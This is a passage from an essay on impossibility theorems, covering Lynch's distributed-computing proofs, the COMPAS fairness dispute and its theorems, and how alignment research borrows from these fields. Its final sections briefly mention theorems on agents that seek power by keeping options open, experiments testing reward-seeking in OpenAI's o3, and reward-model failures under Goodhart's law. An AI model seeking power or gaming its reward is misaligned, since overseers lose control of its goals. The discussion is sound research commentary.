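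Lynch (1989), in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, counted more than a hundred such theorems and asked what good they were, since none of them enables a computer to do anything new. Her most obvious answer was that people can learn from them when to stop looking for an algorithm. But she noticed that most developers keep trying even after seeing a proof. She thought this was because they usually have some flexibility in their goals, not because they are obstinate. A developer who can't have certainty may settle for a system that works with high enough probability.

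The theorem then leads developers to state more exactly what their system achieves. Lynch knew of designers who were surprised to learn that no system could guarantee what they thought theirs did. They kept the project and clarified their claims. Agarwal proposes that AI companies do the same by saying which property of a safety certificate they have given up.

Lynch also had a reply to people who say they already knew a result. The designer who said "of course" probably couldn't have said exactly what was impossible, and the exact conditions can matter. Lynch and two colleagues proved that messages can't be delivered reliably over a channel that loses packets if the set of packet labels is limited and there is a fixed limit on how many packets a message needs in the best case. Network engineers found the result natural. The best-case condition looked like a technicality, but other researchers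 found a procedure that delivers messages reliably when that condition is dropped. The procedure is impractical because it sends more and more packets for each new message and so keeps getting slower, but it shows that the folk wisdom was false as people had stated it.

Trying to prove that a task is impossible can also lead to a method for doing it. Lynch and her colleagues once tried to prove that $n$ machines need a shared memory with $n$ possible values to take turns without shutting any of them out. Their attempts kept failing, but they learned from the failures what a working algorithm would have to look like, and they found one that needs only about $n/2$ values. Lynch said she had guessed wrong about half the time about whether a task was possible, and she advised people to alternate between working on the proof and working on the algorithm.

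She did not think every impossibility proof was useful. A proof from very general axioms might apply to no system, so she told researchers to check that some interesting system satisfies the axioms. Critics often raise the same doubt about alignment theorems.

### Two standards for the same risk score

American courts use a tool called COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend.

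Both statements were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why with four quantities for each group. The base rate $p$ is the share of people who reoffend. Precision is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high-risk. Simple counting connects them:

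$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \cdot (1-\text{miss rate}).$$

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. For example, take 1,000 people from each of two groups, with a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in both:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
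| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone rated high-risk | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 150 | 90 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 0.30 | 0.13 |

Raising the second group's false-positive rate to 0.30 would require rating 210 of its non-reoffenders as high-risk instead of 90. If the miss rate stayed the same, precision in that group would fall to 0.5. A high-risk rating would then mean a 70 percent chance of reoffending in the first group and a 50 percent chance in the second, so Northpointe's defense would no longer hold.

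In the Broward County data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. With the table's precision and miss rate, these base rates would give false-positive rates of about 0.31 and 0.19. The gap ProPublica found was wider, partly because COMPAS also missed fewer Black reoffenders than white ones. Some critics said ProPublica had set the cutoff for "high-risk" too low, but Chouldechova also found a large gap at the higher cutoff they preferred.

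She also worked out how this affects punishment. If a high-risk rating adds ten months to a sentence, non-reoffenders in the table's first group serve three extra months on average, and those in the second group serve about 1.3. She regards fairness as "a social and ethical concept", so in her view statistics can't settle whether this difference is acceptable.

### The theorem about scores

In a paper from the same period, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem about scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions:

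- Scores are calibrated within each group, so that 60 percent of the people in a group who get a score of 0.6 reoffend.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the two groups have the same base rate or the tool predicts perfectly.

The core of the argument takes a few lines. Let $y$ be the average score of reoffenders and $x$ the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate $p$, so

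$$p = p\,y + (1-p)\,x.$$

The last two conditions require the same $x$ and $y$ in both groups. If the base rates differ, this equation has to hold for two different values of $p$, and the only solution is $y = 1$ and $x = 0$. Every reoffender then gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0, which is perfect prediction.

The theorem applies no matter who or what produces the scores, and Kleinberg and his colleagues explicitly include human judges. So a court can't avoid the conflict by getting rid of the software.

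Smola and Smola (2026) report in *The Pokémon Theorem* that people who studied educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had already proposed several definitions of fairness and shown that they can't all hold at once. The 2016 papers still mattered, although the basic idea was forty years old and the proof was short. ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing in public about a tool that courts were using, and the theorems explained why neither side could win by recalculating its figures.

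### Whether nearly fair is fair enough

The theorems concern exact equality. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum et al., 2023), the most direct challenge to how people had used the theorems, argues that practitioners rarely need exact equality. Depending on the use, a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points between groups may be acceptable. Bell and colleagues added such tolerances to the equation and asked which combinations of error rates remain possible.

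The effect is easy to see if the first group keeps the numbers from the table above, while the second group's precision and miss rate may each differ by 5 points:

| Group | Base rate | Precision | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Second, with a closer base rate | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Second, as before | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

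With base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, every difference is at most 5 points. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the false-positive rates still differ by 13 points. A tolerance of 10 points would be enough even in that case, because a precision of 0.60 and a miss rate of 0.20 would raise the second group's false-positive rate to 0.23.

An equation can show only that a combination of rates is arithmetically possible, so Bell and colleagues also searched for models that achieve it on five real datasets. They found many that met three supposedly conflicting standards within a small margin. Meeting all three was often easier when resources were limited, for instance when a lender had only a few loans to give out.

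Bell and colleagues also write that the original theorems led researchers and practitioners to design audits and corrections around a single measure of fairness, although several may matter at once. A school that offers tutoring to students at risk of failing, for example, may want to select equal numbers from two groups and also avoid passing over the students in one group who need help most. If Bell and colleagues are right, the theorems changed practice partly because people read more into them than the proofs supported, as readers of von Neumann did.

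Kleinberg and colleagues had already considered approximate fairness in 2016. Their second theorem shows that as the tolerances shrink toward zero, either the base rates must approach equality or the predictions must approach perfection, which is consistent with the later results. The theorem doesn't specify how far apart the base rates can be at a tolerance of 5 points, which a court or a lender needs to know. But closer base rates or better predictions do make approximate fairness easier to achieve, as the theorem implies. For example, with a precision of 0.9 and a miss rate of 0.1 in both groups, base rates of 0.5 and 0.3 give false-positive rates of only 0.10 and 0.04.

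A small tolerance can still affect many people. Among 100,000 defendants who would not reoffend, a difference of 5 percentage points means 5,000 more people rated high-risk. Bell and colleagues leave the choice of tolerance to the people involved and offer a way to check in advance whether it is achievable. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) agrees with them and argues that the theorems often overstate the trade-offs practitioners face.

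Other researchers have looked for assumptions to change, much as people did in distributed computing. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) surveys several attempts. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar require calibration only for the scores and equal error rates only for the decisions based on them, and they work out when scores can satisfy both. Jung and colleagues assume that people respond to the rule that judges them. In their model, the rule that minimizes crime has equal error rates even when this isn't required, as long as the evidence about individuals is equally informative in both groups.

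Smola and Smola prove a broader impossibility theorem, that passing a finite list of fairness tests never certifies that a model is fair, even when the base rates are equal. Each test compares the average of some quantity in the two groups. If the groups' data differ at all, then however many tests the model has passed, there is another quantity whose averages differ.

The proof is sound, but under its definition any such difference is unfair. If a lender's data include height, equal average height for men and women is a fairness test in this sense, and every lender fails it. Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable proxy is similarly strict. Smola and Smola's result about approximate fairness is more useful. They calculate how much predictive information a model must lose to reach a given level of fairness, and find that the loss rises with the difference in base rates.

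### Comparisons that alignment researchers have drawn

Some alignment researchers have used other fields to defend their theoretical work. Adam Shimi argues that alignment concerns a technology that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can test a solution on the real problem or improve it by trial and error. He wants researchers to use every way of gaining knowledge they can find, including experiments, and to say which one they are using. Otherwise, he thinks, critics get no further than noticing that a method looks strange, and newcomers learn the vocabulary without learning how to judge a result.

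One of Shimi's examples from theoretical computer science is the simplex algorithm, which companies use for planning problems such as scheduling deliveries. It takes exponentially long in the worst case but is fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by showing that the bad cases are so rare and isolated that a small random change to the input almost always removes them. Turner proved that most reward functions favor keeping options open, and Shimi compares the ones that don't to the simplex algorithm's bad cases. A designer who aims for such a reward function and misses slightly will therefore probably end up with a power-seeking agent.

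To support that conclusion, the theorem would need to cover small changes like Spielman and Teng's random ones, which resemble ordinary errors in data. Turner's proof swaps the rewards of whole outcomes, which is a large change and not obviously a mistake a designer would make. Shimi raises this himself and suggests that critics ask what happens if the proof allows only small changes.

He also compares Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that a highly capable agent could have almost any goal, to results about the P versus NP problem, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Some of those results show that certain techniques can't settle the question by themselves, so mathematicians can quickly reject any proof that uses only those techniques. Shimi thinks the orthogonality thesis, even if it has exceptions, similarly lets researchers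 quickly reject any argument that AI will share human values merely because it is intelligent.

A colleague complained that Shimi's work assumed that alignment has a solution. Shimi replied that he was open to impossibility arguments too, and sent the colleague a classic paper on impossibility proofs in distributed computing.

Researchers can now run alignment experiments on capable models, such as the tests of reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3, so the case for special methods is weaker than it was. Future systems may behave differently, so Shimi's warning about what such experiments can establish still applies. He also asks researchers to say how a result is supposed to produce knowledge, which would help critics whichever method the researchers use.

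### Where the comparison breaks down

The 1985 theorem and the fairness theorems are among the most successful impossibility results in computing, so they are a high standard for judging alignment theorems. Lynch wrote that the 1985 paper, "unlike most impossibility results", had received a lot of attention, even from practitioners. Most of her hundred proofs did not get that attention. An alignment theorem that few engineers have heard of may be no more obscure than a typical theorem about distributed computing.

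The theorems that changed practice concerned systems people were already running. A database designer could find the point where one slow machine held up all the others, and ProPublica could count the defendants whom COMPAS had rated wrongly. Thornley's theorems are mostly about agents that nobody has built yet, so critics can still dispute what preferences those agents would have. The theorems about Goodhart's law are closer to the successful cases, since engineers use reward models every day and have measured how they fail.

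Agreed definitions only partly explain why impossibility results changed practice in other fields. Lynch recalls that early papers on how machines can take turns each seemed to solve a slightly different problem. Researchers wrote exact definitions only when they needed them for an impossibility proof, and the definitions improved as more people tried to prove and refute results. Fairness research had too many definitions, and its impossibility theorems mattered because people disagreed about which to use. Work on impossibility theorems could improve definitions in alignment too.

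Both fields had definitions that people could check against records. Anyone can see whether two machines stored different decisions, and anyone with the data can calculate a false-positive rate. It is much harder to check whether a machine has inferred what a person really wants. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem implies that nobody can detect a wrong inference from the person's behavior, so users could go a long time without noticing one.

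The remedies also differ in what happens when their assumptions are false. If a network is slower than its designers assumed, machines that follow Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer's procedure stop making progress but never record contradictory decisions, so an engineer can adopt the timing assumption without being sure it always holds. A machine that relies on a false normative assumption keeps pursuing the wrong goal.
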